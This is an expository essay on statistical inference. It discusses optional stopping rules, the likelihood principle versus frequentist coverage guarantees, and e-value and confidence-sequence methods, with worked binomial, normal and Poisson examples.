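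There is also a limit on how often a researcher can mislead someone about a hypothesis with a positive prior probability. Suppose you think a claim is 10% likely, and the researcher keeps sampling until your posterior reaches 50%. Your odds must rise ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1, so if the claim is false and the alternative is a single hypothesis or a fixed average of several, the researcher succeeds at most 1/9 of the time. Fletcher reports general results of this kind from Savage, Kerridge, Cornfield, and Kadane and colleagues. These results require priors that obey countable additivity, the ordinary rule for adding up infinitely many probabilities, which a flat prior over all real numbers violates.

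All these guarantees depend on the prior. If the 6/7 recovery rate is correct for only 10% of Gandenberger's researchers, then among 1,600 of them, 160 reach a ratio of 8 when the rate is correct and 180 reach it when the rate is wrong. Someone who assumed even odds would be 89% confident in a claim that is right 47% of the time. But the same would be true of samples of fixed size that gave a ratio of exactly 8, so the error comes from the prior rather than from ignoring the stopping rule.

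The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Stopping rules and Bayesian analysis* (2014), blames such problems on combining Bayesian inference with non-Bayesian decisions. For example, someone might announce a discovery whenever a posterior interval excludes 0, without considering the cost of being wrong. This mismatch explains some of the trouble, but researchers do use posterior intervals that way, so the error rates in the table are a concern for them.

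### Biased estimates and pooled data

Optional stopping can also bias estimates. In an example from Berger and Wolpert, a researcher stops after one trial if it succeeds and after two otherwise, then estimates θ by the proportion of successes. If θ = 1/2, the estimate is 1 with probability 1/2, 1/2 with probability 1/4 and 0 with probability 1/4, so it averages 0.625.

The bias disappears if we pool the trials. Each experiment has 0.75 successes and 1.5 trials on average, so the pooled proportion is 0.75/1.5, or 1/2. The average of the estimates is too high because an experiment that stops after a success on the first trial counts as much as one that takes two trials.

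*Frequentist and Bayesian Confidence Intervals* gives a general argument that pooling many experiments leads to the right answer, whatever the stopping rule. It treats the experiments as one endless series of observations, cut wherever the stopping rule applies. The cuts don't change any observation, and multiplying the likelihoods of the pieces gives the likelihood of the whole series. The paper nevertheless calls the stopping rule principle "hard to digest".

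The argument shows that likelihoods from optionally stopped experiments are safe to combine. It helps less when a reader sees only one experiment, or when a reviewer averages published estimates without weighting them by the amount of data. Medical trials that stop early for benefit have a reputation for exaggerating effects. In *Bias and Conditioning in Sequential Medical Trials*, Nardini and Sprenger consider this reputation undeserved.

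### Whether intentions are evidence

When Barnard told Savage about the stopping rule principle in 1952, Savage thought it scandalous that a professional could propose an idea "so patently wrong". Ten years later he could hardly believe that anyone resisted an idea "so patently right".

Berger and Wolpert defend the principle with a story about a scientist who has 100 normal observations with variance 1 and an average of 0.2, which gives a z of 2. This is significant at the 5% level if the scientist always meant to stop at 100. But the statistician asks what he would have done if the result had not been significant, and he says he would have taken another 100 observations. A plan with two tests needs a threshold of 2.18, so the result is no longer significant. The scientist takes the extra observations and gets a z of 2.2, but says he would have taken yet another 100 if this result had fallen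 short and his grant had been renewed. The statistician then can't say whether the result is significant until the funding decision is made.

Mayo calls this account of frequentist statistics "crazy". In *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs*, she argues that a researcher who planned 100 observations and stopped there can report the ordinary p-value, even if they might have been tempted to continue after a disappointing result. If that temptation mattered, no p-value would be valid, because almost any researcher might have searched the data for something else to report.

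She is right about a researcher with a fixed plan, but the scientist in the story didn't have one. A commenter under her post replied that to calculate a p-value, we must know or assume what the researchers would have done with different data. Another commenter, John Byrd, thought the focus should be on the design protocol, not on anyone's thoughts. This seems to be the best frequentist answer, because a written protocol is public and defines the error rates without requiring us to guess what the researchers were thinking. However, it means that an experiment without a protocol has no definite p-value, even if its data are excellent.

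Mayo also rejects the description of stopping rules as intentions. In *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013), she writes that stopping rules make "real alterations to the probative capacity of the test". Testing repeatedly gives a false hypothesis more chances to appear well supported, much as searching many places for a new particle does. Defenders of the likelihood principle agree that this is true of the procedure, but deny that it changes what a particular set of data shows.

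Katie Steele suggested in 2013 that so many people feel the stopping rule matters because, when someone else runs the experiment, the choice of rule reveals something about the experimenter's attitudes, and we wrongly extend this to cases where it reveals nothing. But it's unclear what we should infer from an experimenter's determination to find an effect. As Mayo and Michael Kruse pointed out, such a person might be trying to deceive us, or might already know that the effect is real. Fletcher adds that if the choice reveals something about θ, the rule is informative, so the stopping rule principle doesn't apply.

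Fletcher thinks evidence should depend at least partly on reliability, by which he means how rarely an experiment supports a false hypothesis or counts against a true one. In his example, the proportion of white-eyed flies in a population is either 0.5 or 0.6. One researcher samples flies until the data favour 0.6 or the sample reaches seven flies. If the true proportion is 0.5, this researcher ends up with data favouring 0.6 about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a researcher who always samples seven flies. Under the stopping rule principle, the two researchers have the same evidence whenever they get the same results from seven flies.

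The misleading evidence behind the 73% figure is very weak. A single white-eyed fly favours 0.6 over 0.5 by only 1.2 to 1, and the researcher stops as soon as the data favour 0.6 at all, so the final ratio is never higher than that. Evidence of this strength would move someone from even odds to about 55%. The example shows that a stopping rule can make slight support for a false hypothesis common, which likelihoodists do not deny. Fletcher acknowledges that committed defenders of the principle can accept this conclusion, though he considers it a serious drawback.

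Berger and Wolpert argue that letting the stopping rule affect an estimate also has a drawback. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a researcher runs a single trial or follows the plan that allows a second trial after a failure. The first trial succeeds, so the data are the same under both plans. To correct for bias, the researcher estimates θ as 1 under the first plan and 0.9 under the second. Reporting 0.95 in both cases would give a smaller squared error on average, whatever θ is. Fletcher replies that the argument relies on conditionality, which already conflicts with his requirement of reliability. He is right, but he must then reject conditionality even when a coin toss chooses the experiment, as in Cox's example of two instruments, where the case for conditionality is strongest.

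A more modest view is that stopping rules matter before the experiment but not after it. Backe argues that both Bayesians and frequentists should refuse to use some optional stopping rules because experiments that use them would be unreliable. Fletcher notes that this leaves open what to do with data from someone who used such a rule anyway.

Gandenberger offers Bayesians a reason to penalise data from experiments with biased stopping rules in some cases. The people who design an experiment often want different things from those who act on its results. A drug company may prefer the plan most likely to win approval, while a regulator wants the plan most likely to show whether the drug works. If the regulator ignores stopping rules, the company has no reason to choose the plan the regulator prefers. A regulator who commits in advance to demanding stronger evidence from biased plans can therefore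 get better experiments, while agreeing that the stopping rule doesn't change the evidence the data provide.

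## Coverage guarantees and the likelihood principle

A regulator who wants good experiments cares how often a method goes wrong. If the method reports a set of values for θ, the usual guarantee is its coverage. Let S(x) be the set it reports after outcome x. The coverage at θ is then

C(θ) = the sum of f(x; θ) over all outcomes x for which S(x) contains θ

The observed likelihood function can't determine a method's coverage, because it gives f(x; θ) only for the outcome that occurred. Coverage also depends on the probabilities of the other outcomes and the sets the method would have reported for them.

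### The same intervals in two designs

Suppose we always report every θ with a relative likelihood of at least 0.147. This rule obeys the likelihood principle. For a normal measurement with known variance it gives the usual 95% interval, the reading plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. For three successes in twelve trials, the interval runs from 0.07 to 0.53 under either plan.

But the coverage differs between the plans. Suppose θ is 1/2. If the researcher fixes twelve trials, the interval contains 1/2 whenever there are three to nine successes, which happens 96% of the time. If the researcher waits for the third success, the interval contains 1/2 only if that success comes on trials four to twelve, which happens 86% of the time. Most of the misses occur when the first three trials are all successes, which has a probability of 1/8. An experiment with twelve fixed trials can't end that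 way, because it continues after the third trial.

A method that follows the likelihood principle must give the same set after any two outcomes with proportional likelihoods, even if they come from different designs, so it can't adjust to the sampling plan. If it guarantees 95% coverage, the guarantee must hold in every design where we use it.

A method can both guarantee coverage and obey the likelihood principle. Always reporting "θ is between 0 and 1" does both, and so do some more useful methods. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* compares three standard methods, Bayesian, confidence and likelihood intervals, and none of them does both.

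A method calibrated to one design will usually violate the principle, though. The 95% upper limits for θ were 0.53 with twelve trials fixed and 0.47 with sampling to the third success, because each limit is as low as it can be while missing θ at most 5% of the time under its own design. Both researchers could report 0.53 and keep at least 95% coverage, but the one who waited for the third success would lose some precision. Jiang and colleagues see no need to lose precision in this way if we are confident in the sampling model and the stopping rule.

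The conflict remains even without committing to a particular method. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota consider a rule that pairs each outcome with every set that some method with sufficient coverage would report, and this rule also breaks the principle. If a method leaves out some θ after outcome x, then when that θ is true, the method is wrong at least as often as x occurs. So a 95% method can leave out only values that give x a probability of 5% or less. If the number of trials is fixed at twelve, three successes have a probability above 5% for every θ from about 0.08 to 0.51, so the set must include all of these values. A third success on trial twelve has a probability above 5% only for θ from about 0.17 to 0.35. The second researcher could therefore report just that narrow range, as long as they reported "anything from 0 to 1" after every other outcome. This method has 95% coverage, though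 nobody would use it.

### Birnbaum's confidence concept

Birnbaum came to think that control over errors mattered more than the principle he had derived. Mayo's post *A. Birnbaum* (2016) reproduces Birnbaum's 1970 letter to *Nature*, in which he wrote that if statistical practice had "one rock in a shifting scene", it was what he called the confidence concept of evidence, not likelihood. This concept includes Neyman and Pearson's techniques for limiting the probability of seriously misleading interpretations, along with sufficiency and some uses of conditioning. Birnbaum admitted that it combined parts of incompatible theories and that nobody had fully formalised it.

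He gave up the likelihood principle in stages. According to Mayo, by 1968 he found it plausible only when θ has just two possible values, chosen in advance. This exception makes sense because the 1/k limit on the probability of a misleading likelihood ratio holds for two fixed hypotheses, but not when the alternative is the best-fitting one chosen after seeing the data.

Birnbaum (1977) stated the requirement for two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, in *The Neyman-Pearson Theory as Decision Theory, and as Inference Theory*. Under a plausible concept of evidence, strong evidence for H₂ over H₁ must be rare when H₁ is true and much more common when H₂ is true. He had in mind a geneticist who concludes that two genes lie on the same chromosome. Unlike a manufacturer deciding whether to sell a batch of lamps, the geneticist is judging evidence, not choosing an action.

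Birnbaum graded such conclusions by the test's two error rates. He called a rejection of H₁ strong evidence for H₂ if the test wrongly rejects H₁ 6% of the time and wrongly rejects H₂ 8% of the time. He called the evidence very strong if the rates were 1% and 20%, and worthless, like a coin toss, if they were 50% each.

Pratt (1977), in *'Decisions' as Statistical Evidence and Birnbaum's 'Confidence Concept'*, replied that low error rates can accompany weak evidence. Suppose a reading is normal with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 under H₁ and 2.96 under H₂. A test that rejects H₁ above 1.555 has Birnbaum's error rates of 6% and 8%. A reading just above 1.555 favours H₂ by only 1.25 to 1, while a reading of 4 favours it by about 1,700 to 1, yet both count as equally strong evidence under Birnbaum's concept. If the means are 0 and 5, the experiment is more powerful, but a reading of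 2.5 is halfway between them and favours neither hypothesis. Pratt also regretted that Birnbaum had never, as far as Pratt knew, explained what was wrong with his own 1962 argument.

Pratt is right about the grades, but we can keep Birnbaum's requirement without them. The requirement is a condition that a measure of evidence should meet, not itself a measure. Accepting it doesn't require rejecting the likelihood principle, since a method can use only the likelihood function and still have low error rates. But it is a reason not to treat the best-fitting rival's likelihood as strong evidence.

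### Mayo's principle and methods for strangers

Mayo requires more generally that inferences take account of error probabilities, and calls this the frequentist principle of evidence. In the 2016 post she finds Birnbaum's version still too "behavioristic", because it seems to use error rates set before the data are seen. Her own measure, severity, uses the actual result. The severity of the claim that a mean is greater than 1 is the probability that the reading would have been lower than the one observed if the mean were 1. This is 71% for a reading of 1.555 and 99.9% for a reading of 4, so severity distinguishes Pratt's two cases. But it still depends on the probabilities of readings that nobody observed, so it can differ between outcomes with proportional likelihoods.

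Martin defends coverage on more practical grounds. At the time of the older debates, a scientist with a new problem consulted a statistician. Now the scientist finds a method with a search engine and applies it, and its inventor never hears about the problem. That scientist needs some assurance that the method gives a right answer in most of its uses. Even Bayesians try to provide this assurance. Martin checked the 45 papers in the 2022 volume of the journal *Bayesian Analysis* and found that 37 put significant weight on how their methods perform in repeated use.

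Coverage at every θ also protects users who don't know which values of θ are common. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) notes that a method with this property is right often enough on average, whatever distribution the true values come from. A Bayesian method lacks this protection if its prior is wrong. Suppose a program assumes that θ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and takes one reading of θ with normal error, also of standard deviation 1. Its 95% interval is half the reading plus or minus 1.39. If the values of θ that users study actually have a standard deviation of 3, only 62% of these intervals contain θ. The ordinary interval, the reading plus or minus 1.96, is wider but contains θ 95% of the time whether that standard deviation is 1 or 3.

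This is a good reason to demand coverage from published methods, but it doesn't show that the coverage figure measures the evidence in one user's data. In some cases the figure clearly doesn't measure that evidence.

### A 50% interval that must contain θ

In Welch's example, two readings each fall at random within half a unit of θ. The interval between them has 50% coverage, because each reading is equally likely to fall on either side of θ, and so they fall on opposite sides half the time. But two readings on the same side of θ can't be more than half a unit apart, so if the gap is larger than that, the interval is certain to contain θ.

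The gap exceeds 1/2 in a quarter of cases. In the other three quarters, the interval contains θ only one time in three. Someone who offered even odds on every interval would lose three quarters of their bets to an opponent who looked at the gap before choosing a side.

Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, turn this example into a rescue. A submarine 10 metres long is lost, with a hatch at its midpoint. Two bubbles rise from random points along its length, and the rescuers have one chance to drop a line to the hatch. Four methods for locating the hatch all have 50% coverage:

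| Method | Length, bubbles 0.5 m apart | Coverage at this gap | Length, bubbles 9 m apart | Coverage at this gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the bubbles ± 1.46 m | 2.9 m | 31% | 2.9 m | 100% |
| Interval between the bubbles | 0.5 m | 5% | 9 m | 100% |
| Same interval, without impossible positions | 0.5 m | 5% | 1 m | 100% |
| Middle half of the possible positions | 4.75 m | 50% | 0.5 m | 50% |

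When the bubbles are half a metre apart, the hatch could be anywhere along 9.5 metres. Yet the second and third methods give very short intervals in this case. A frequentist could have good reason to choose the third method, because it comes from the most powerful test.

Neyman wouldn't have considered this an objection to his theory. In 1937 he asked whether the coverage is the probability that a particular computed interval contains the true value, and wrote that "the answer is obviously in the negative". Morey and colleagues criticize researchers who interpret coverage as that probability. They note that the problem also affects the standard Student's *t* interval for a mean. Its wider intervals contain the mean more often than its narrower ones, although all have the same stated coverage.

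### Conditioning on the gap

A frequentist can fix the problem in Welch's example without a prior by conditioning on the gap, d, which is ancillary. Given d, the midpoint of the readings is equally likely to be anywhere within (1−d)/2 of θ, so the midpoint plus or minus (1−d)/4 contains θ half the time for every value of d. This is the last method in the table, and a Bayesian with a flat prior would report the same interval.

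In 1939, Welch himself argued against conditioning because it reduces power on average. For 68% coverage, a fixed interval needs to extend only 0.217 on each side of the midpoint, while the conditional interval extends 0.34(1−d), which averages 0.227. According to *Lectures on Statistics in Theory*, most modern writers consider the example an obvious argument for conditioning, except in industrial settings where only average performance matters. They seem right, since the fixed interval achieves its slightly shorter average length by missing θ more often when the readings are close together.

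Conditioning on the gap doesn't go as far as the likelihood principle, because the guarantee still averages over the other midpoints that could have occurred with that gap. Suppose θ is 10.25 and the researcher takes a second reading only if the first is below 10, which here means between 9.75 and 10. If the two readings are very close together, their midpoint also lies in about that range. The interval extends only about a quarter of a unit from the midpoint, so it nearly always misses θ. The likelihood function is the same as if the researcher had planned two readings from the start, so the evidence is the same under the principle, but the 50% conditional guarantee no longer holds.

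In other problems there is nothing useful to condition on. The number of trials is constant under one of our two plans, and its distribution depends on θ under the other. Neither researcher therefore has an equivalent of the gap, and their p-values still differ. Conditioning on the complete data, as the likelihood principle in effect requires, leaves only one outcome. The interval from that outcome either contains θ or doesn't, so there is no coverage rate to report.

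### Why large samples hide the conflict

With a lot of data, these disagreements usually become too small to notice. In a regular model, the likelihood is smooth, its peak is not at the edge of the possible values, and the number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow. Near the peak, the relative likelihood is then approximately

η ≈ exp(−z²/2)

where z is the distance from the maximum likelihood estimate in standard errors. The condition η ≥ 0.147 becomes "within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate".

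This is also approximately the 95% confidence interval, because the estimate is nearly normally distributed around the true θ. The Bayesian interval is similar too, because as the likelihood gets narrower, any smooth prior that is positive near the peak becomes almost flat across it and hardly affects the posterior.

The stopping plan matters less as well. With 300 successes in 1,200 trials, a value of θ that has a p-value of 5.0% if the number of trials was fixed in advance has a p-value of 4.5% if the researcher planned to stop at the 300th success. The upper limits for θ under the two plans differ by less than 0.001.

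More data don't bring the coverage closer to 95% if the model isn't regular. In Welch's problem, the relative likelihood is 1 for every θ consistent with the readings and 0 for every other value, so the interval with η ≥ 0.147 always contains θ, however many readings we take. With the numbered tanks, the same threshold gives about 85% coverage if the enemy made very many tanks, however many of them we capture. The threshold can also fail to give about 95% coverage if the estimate is at a boundary, if each observation adds a new nuisance parameter, or if the researcher samples until the interval excludes a chosen value.

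The agreement also holds only for intervals. When we test whether θ has one exact value, Bayesian and frequentist conclusions can differ greatly in samples of any size, as in Berger and Wolpert's example with 10,000 observations.

### The physicists' debate

Particle physicists often search for rare events, so they can't rely on large samples. *Frequentist and Bayesian Confidence Intervals*, by the physicist Günter Zech, reports that the methods usually give very similar results but can differ considerably when there are few events, large measurement errors or parameters with physical limits. Zech counts at least eight methods for setting an upper limit on the average number of events.

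For three observed events, *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* gives these 68% intervals for the mean of a Poisson distribution, the standard model for such counts:

| Method | Interval | Guarantees coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Central confidence interval | 1.37 to 5.92 | Yes |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.58 to 5.08 | No |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 2.09 to 5.92 | No |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 1.72 to 5.27 | No |

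With 300 events, all four would agree to within about one event at each end.

Zech prefers likelihood because confidence intervals can exclude a well-supported value and include a poorly supported one. Suppose one value of θ predicts a reading with a standard deviation of 1, and the reading is 1.5 away from the prediction. Another value predicts it with a standard deviation of 10, and the reading is 5 away. The data favour the first value by 3.7 to 1, but a central 68% interval excludes it and includes the second, because the reading is only half a standard deviation from the second prediction. Zech concedes that likelihood is "unfair" to the vaguer hypothesis, which is less likely to be included in a likelihood interval when it is true.

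A neutrino experiment produced a more striking conflict. The physicists expected 2.8 background events on average and observed no events. If μ is the average number of signal events, the likelihood is e^(−μ−2.8), which is proportional to e^(−μ), so the expected background doesn't affect the relative likelihood of different values of μ. This makes sense because, with no events, there were no background events to confuse with a signal.

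The simplest 90% confidence limit is nevertheless 2.3 minus the expected background, or −0.5, which rules out every possible signal. Its coverage is still valid, because with no signal the experiment would record zero events 6% of the time, and a 90% limit may be wrong 10% of the time. But a worse detector, with more background, would give an even lower limit from the same result. The physicists Gary Feldman and Robert Cousins developed a method that avoids empty intervals, but when no events are recorded, essentially all confidence intervals still become narrower as the expected background rises.

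Zech says most particle physicists favour frequentist intervals in principle but use more or less Bayesian ones in practice. One reason is that the flat prior and the frequentist method give the same upper limit for a Poisson mean when there is no background, such as the 5.92 in the table. With a known background, the flat prior's limits cover the true value more often than the stated confidence level requires, which many physicists accept in order to obey the likelihood principle. When no events are observed, the flat prior gives a 90% upper limit of 2.3 signal events, whatever the expected background.

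## Keeping coverage while obeying the principle, and what it costs

In 1969 Birnbaum concluded that no adequate concept of evidence could both respect the likelihood principle and make misleading evidence rare. Walley (2002) argues in *Reconciling frequentist properties with the likelihood principle* that this conclusion was premature. A method can obey the principle and keep its coverage if its sets are wide enough for every design in which people use it. The extra width makes the method less efficient, by an amount that depends on how many designs it has to cover.

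### Calibrating the relative likelihood

Martin starts with a single design. For each θ, he calculates how often data from that design would fit θ as badly as the actual data do, or worse:

π(θ) = P_θ{η(X,θ) ≤ η(x,θ)}

Here x is the observed outcome, X is any outcome the design could produce, and P_θ is the probability if θ is the true value. The result is a p-value based on ranking outcomes by their relative likelihood.

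With three successes in twelve trials, θ = 1/2 has a relative likelihood of 0.21. If the researcher fixed the number of trials at twelve, the outcomes that give θ = 1/2 a relative likelihood as low or lower are three or fewer successes and nine or more. They account for 598 of the 4,096 possible sequences, so π(1/2) is 0.146. This is twice the earlier p-value of 0.073, which included only three or fewer successes.

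If the researcher sampled until the third success, waits of twelve or more trials fit θ = 1/2 at least this badly, with a total probability of 3.3%. The shortest possible wait, three successes in the first three trials, also fits at least this badly and has a probability of 12.5%. Adding the two probabilities gives π(1/2) = 0.158.

The 95% set contains every θ with π(θ) above 0.05. At the true θ, the value of π for an outcome is the total probability of all outcomes that fit that θ no better than it does. The outcomes with π at or below 0.05 therefore have a total probability of at most 5%. The set misses the true θ only after one of these outcomes, so its coverage is at least 95%.

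Calibrated values, unlike relative likelihoods, also have the same meaning in every model. A relative likelihood of 0.05 corresponds to a calibrated value of 1.4% for a normal measurement, 5% for a captured tank and 98% for Basu's urn. In the urn, the true value nearly always has a relative likelihood of 0.05, so a relative likelihood that low is not unusual, and the 95% set contains all 981 candidates.

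Martin extends these values to hypotheses in the same way as relative likelihoods, so the data support a claim if its negation gets a low value. After calibration, this avoids false confidence. If a claim is false, its negation contains the true θ, so the negation can get a value of 0.05 or less only if the true θ does. Calibration limits the chance of that to 5%, so the chance that the data strongly support even one false claim is at most 5%.

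But the calibrated values violate the likelihood principle, because P_θ depends on the design. When the number of trials is fixed at twelve, the value at θ = 1/2 is 0.146 and the 95% interval runs from 0.07 to 0.55. When sampling continues until the third success, the value is 0.158 and the interval runs from 0.06 to 0.53.

### Taking the largest value over several designs

To obey the principle, Martin lists designs that produce the same relative likelihood, calculates π(θ) under each, and reports the largest value. If the list contains only our two plans, the reported value at θ = 1/2 is 0.158 whichever plan the researcher followed, and the 95% interval runs from 0.06 to 0.55.

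The coverage guarantee now holds under both plans. The largest p-value for the true θ can be at most 0.05 only if the p-value under the plan actually used is also at most 0.05, which happens at most 5% of the time.

Adding designs to the list cannot shrink the set, because a value of θ stays in the set if any design on the list would keep it. The set hardly grows in this example or in Martin's plots for similar data.

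A longer list of plans requires a wider interval. If the researcher fixed the sample size at 100 normal observations with variance 1, the 95% interval is the average plus or minus 0.196. If the list includes every plan that checks the data after 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 observations, and can stop at any of these checks, the worst plan for a given θ is to stop as soon as the average is far enough from θ. McPherson's threshold of 1.07% for each of ten tests allows for this. It corresponds to 2.55 standard errors, so the interval widens to the average plus or minus 0.255.

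The list can't include every possible stopping rule. Suppose a researcher runs at least twelve trials and then stops as soon as θ = 1/2 fits at least as badly as it does in our data. Three successes in twelve trials would end this experiment at the twelfth trial. Other sequences could take longer, but by the law of the iterated logarithm, the experiment is certain to end eventually, even if θ is 1/2. So π(1/2) is 1 under this plan. There is a similar plan for every other θ strictly between 0 and 1, so if the list included them all, the interval would exclude nothing except perhaps the endpoints.

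Martin suspects that the largest value over all designs would still give tighter results than the averaging method described below. The example shows that it doesn't if the list includes plans with no maximum length. He advises keeping the list short, which is sensible for an analyst who knows that the researcher followed one of a few plans but not which one.

The analyst must also use the same list of plans whatever the actual plan was. If each researcher lists only their own plan, the values are again 0.146 and 0.158.

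### Averaging the likelihood over a prior

Another way to cover many designs is to compare each θ with an average over all values instead of the best-fitting value. Choose a probability distribution Q over θ before seeing the data, and calculate

η_Q(x,θ) = L(θ) / ∫L(t)Q(dt)

The ratio is the likelihood at θ divided by the average likelihood under Q. The 95% set contains every θ for which this ratio is above 0.05. The ratio satisfies the likelihood principle because a constant factor in the likelihood cancels.

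In the running example, let Q be uniform between 0 and 1. The average of θ³(1−θ)⁹ is then 1/2860, and its value at θ = 1/2 is 1/4096. The ratio of the second number to the first is 2860/4096, or about 0.70, under both plans.

To prove that the set has the right coverage, turn the ratio upside down:

E = ∫L(t)Q(dt) / L(θ)

If θ is the true value, the expected value of E is its average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities f(x;θ). If every outcome is possible under θ, this is

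Σ f(x;θ) × [∫f(x;t)Q(dt) / f(x;θ)] = ∫[Σ f(x;t)]Q(dt) = 1

The factor f(x;θ) cancels, and the remaining probabilities add up to 1 for each t. If some outcomes are impossible under θ, the expected value can be lower than 1. So E is an e-value, a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the tested hypothesis is true.

By Markov's inequality, the probability that E is 20 or more is at most 5%. If it were higher, those cases alone would bring E's average above 1. The set leaves out the true θ exactly when E is at least 20, so its coverage is at least 95%.

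The proof uses only the fact that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1, which is true in every design. The same set therefore keeps its coverage whether the researcher fixed the number of trials at twelve, waited for the third success or used some other design.

Martin had conjectured in *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, II. General framework* (2022) that no method could combine a full guarantee of this kind with the likelihood principle. The averaging method seems to do so, at least when there is no prior information to take into account, but its sets are wider, as he expected:

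| Method | Value at θ = 1/2 | 95% interval | Where coverage is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated for twelve fixed trials | 0.146 | 0.07 to 0.55 | That design |
| Calibrated for sampling to third success | 0.158 | 0.06 to 0.53 | That design |
| Larger of the two calibrated values | 0.158 | 0.06 to 0.55 | Both designs |
| Average over a uniform Q | 0.70 | 0.03 to 0.66 | Every design |

The last interval is about 30% wider than the one above it. It is also conservative. If θ is 1/2, the averaging method's 95% intervals contain it 99.4% of the time when the number of trials is fixed at twelve, and 99.9% of the time when sampling continues until the third success.

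### What the choice of Q affects

Q looks like a prior, and E is what Bayesians call a Bayes factor against θ. But the coverage guarantee holds for every Q, so Q doesn't have to represent anyone's opinion, although a poor choice makes the sets wider.

The Bayesian intervals from the program described earlier lost coverage because its prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, was too narrow. If we use that prior as Q, the interval is the reading plus or minus 2.6 for a reading of 0, and plus or minus 5.0 for a reading of 6. A reading that conflicts with Q produces a very wide interval, but the coverage is at least 95% for every θ.

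Q must be fixed before anyone sees the data. If Q were chosen afterwards to fit the data as well as possible, it would put all its weight on the best-fitting value, and η_Q would become the ordinary relative likelihood. In the running example, this would reduce η_Q at θ = 1/2 from 0.70 to 0.21. The coverage proof would then fail, for the same reason that the 1/k limit on misleading likelihood ratios fails when the rival hypothesis is chosen after seeing the data.

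The researcher also can't adapt Q to the design without violating the likelihood principle, just as a Jeffreys prior does.

When there are nuisance parameters, the tested hypothesis covers several parameter values. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) point out in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* that a Bayes factor is then an e-value only on average over the prior for those values. One way to get a guarantee for each value is to calculate a separate e-value for each and use the smallest, as Martin (2025) does in *Regularized e-processes*, but this makes the method even more conservative.

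### Walley's two methods

Walley proved in 2002 that the averaging method satisfies both the likelihood principle and a coverage guarantee. He also studied a method based on a large set of priors. Each prior gives slightly less than half its weight to Q and distributes the rest in any way. The analyst updates all the priors and reports the highest posterior probability that any of them gives a hypothesis. Walley showed that if this number is 10% or less, it can serve as a p-value in every design.

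His examples show how cautious both methods are. Suppose we draw six marbles from a bag with replacement, and only the last one is red. We want to test the hypothesis that the proportion of red marbles is at least 1/2. The p-value is 11% if we planned six draws and 3% if we planned to stop at the first red marble. The set of priors gives a value of 0.46 and the averaging method gives 0.66, so by either method the data are weak evidence against the hypothesis. Both values fall below 5% only when there is one red marble in about twelve draws.

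Such caution is more attractive in Walley's other example, a clinical trial that the statistician Colin Begg discussed in 1990. The trial assigned more patients to whichever treatment was doing better. Eleven patients received the new treatment and all recovered, while the only patient who received the standard treatment did not. Begg and his discussants suggested p-values from 0.0005 to 0.62, depending on the test statistic and what they conditioned on. With a uniform prior, the posterior probability that the new treatment is no better is 0.011, which Walley considers unreasonably low with only one patient in the control group. His own methods give 0.47 and 0.77, and they don't require deciding how to account for the design.

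It seems right that one control patient can't provide strong evidence. But the methods would be just as conservative even if everyone agreed on the design and the right p-value.

With a method that obeys the likelihood principle and keeps its coverage in every design, the analyst also doesn't have to choose between competing ancillary statistics, such as the row and column in Evans's table. Conditioning on an ancillary statistic produces a new design with likelihoods proportional to the original ones, so the method gives the same set, and the coverage guarantee applies to the new design too.

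### A minimum cost

Anyone who wants coverage in every conceivable design must give up some precision. Walley shows this with an artificial experiment that has only two outcomes, A and B. For each θ, A has probability η(θ), the relative likelihood of θ given our actual data, and B has probability 1 − η(θ).

Outcome A then has a likelihood proportional to that of our data, so a method that obeys the principle must report the same set for both. If that set leaves out the true value of θ, the method is wrong whenever A occurs, which has probability η(θ). A 95% method can be wrong at most 5% of the time, so it can leave out a value of θ only if the relative likelihood η(θ) is 0.05 or less.

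For three successes in twelve trials, this means reporting at least the values from 0.04 to 0.60. For a normal mean, the interval must extend at least 2.45 standard errors from the average, compared with 1.96 for a fixed sample size, so it is at least 1.25 times as wide.

The interval must widen much more for the lost submarine, because every possible position of the hatch has a relative likelihood of 1. When the bubbles are half a metre apart, a method that obeys the principle and guarantees even 50% coverage in every design must therefore include all 9.5 metres of possible positions. Conditioning on the distance between the bubbles gave an interval half as long.

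Nobody would run the two-outcome experiment, so it may be reasonable to require coverage only in realistic designs, as Martin does with his short lists. Walley prefers to keep the likelihood principle and accept a weaker coverage guarantee, with some mild assumptions about the sampling rule.

### The cost in data

The averaging method also keeps its coverage when researchers look at their data as they go. If we recalculate E after every observation, then by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5% when θ is the true value. The resulting intervals, one after each observation, form a confidence sequence, which means there is at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true θ. The researcher can stop at any time, for any reason, and report the latest interval.

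Suppose the observations are normal with variance 1. To test each possible mean θ, let Q be a normal distribution centred on that θ with variance 1/10. Q can differ from one θ to another because the coverage proof treats each θ separately. After n observations, the interval extends on either side of the average by

√[(n+10) × ln(400(n+10)/10)] / n

For 100 observations, the interval extends 0.304 on each side, compared with 0.196 for a fixed sample size. The researcher would need about 250 observations to bring it down to 0.196. With a fixed sample size, 42 observations would have been enough to reach 0.304.

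The cost also depends on the tuning constant, which is 10 here:

| Observations | Half-width, fixed sample size | Half-width, confidence sequence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.620 | 1.156 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.196 | 0.304 | 1.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.0196 | 0.0359 | 1.8 |

This constant works best for around 80 observations. A researcher who expects 10,000 could choose a larger constant and get a shorter interval at that sample size. But if researchers with different plans choose different constants, they will report different intervals from the same data, which violates the likelihood principle.

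Walley found similar ratios for successes and failures with a uniform Q. If 30% of the trials succeed, his 95% interval is 1.8 times as wide as the standard one after a thousand trials, 2.2 times after a million and 2.7 times after ten billion. He thinks this has no practical importance because both intervals are very short in large samples. That may be true for a million trials, but a standard interval needs only about 300 trials to be as narrow as his is after a thousand.

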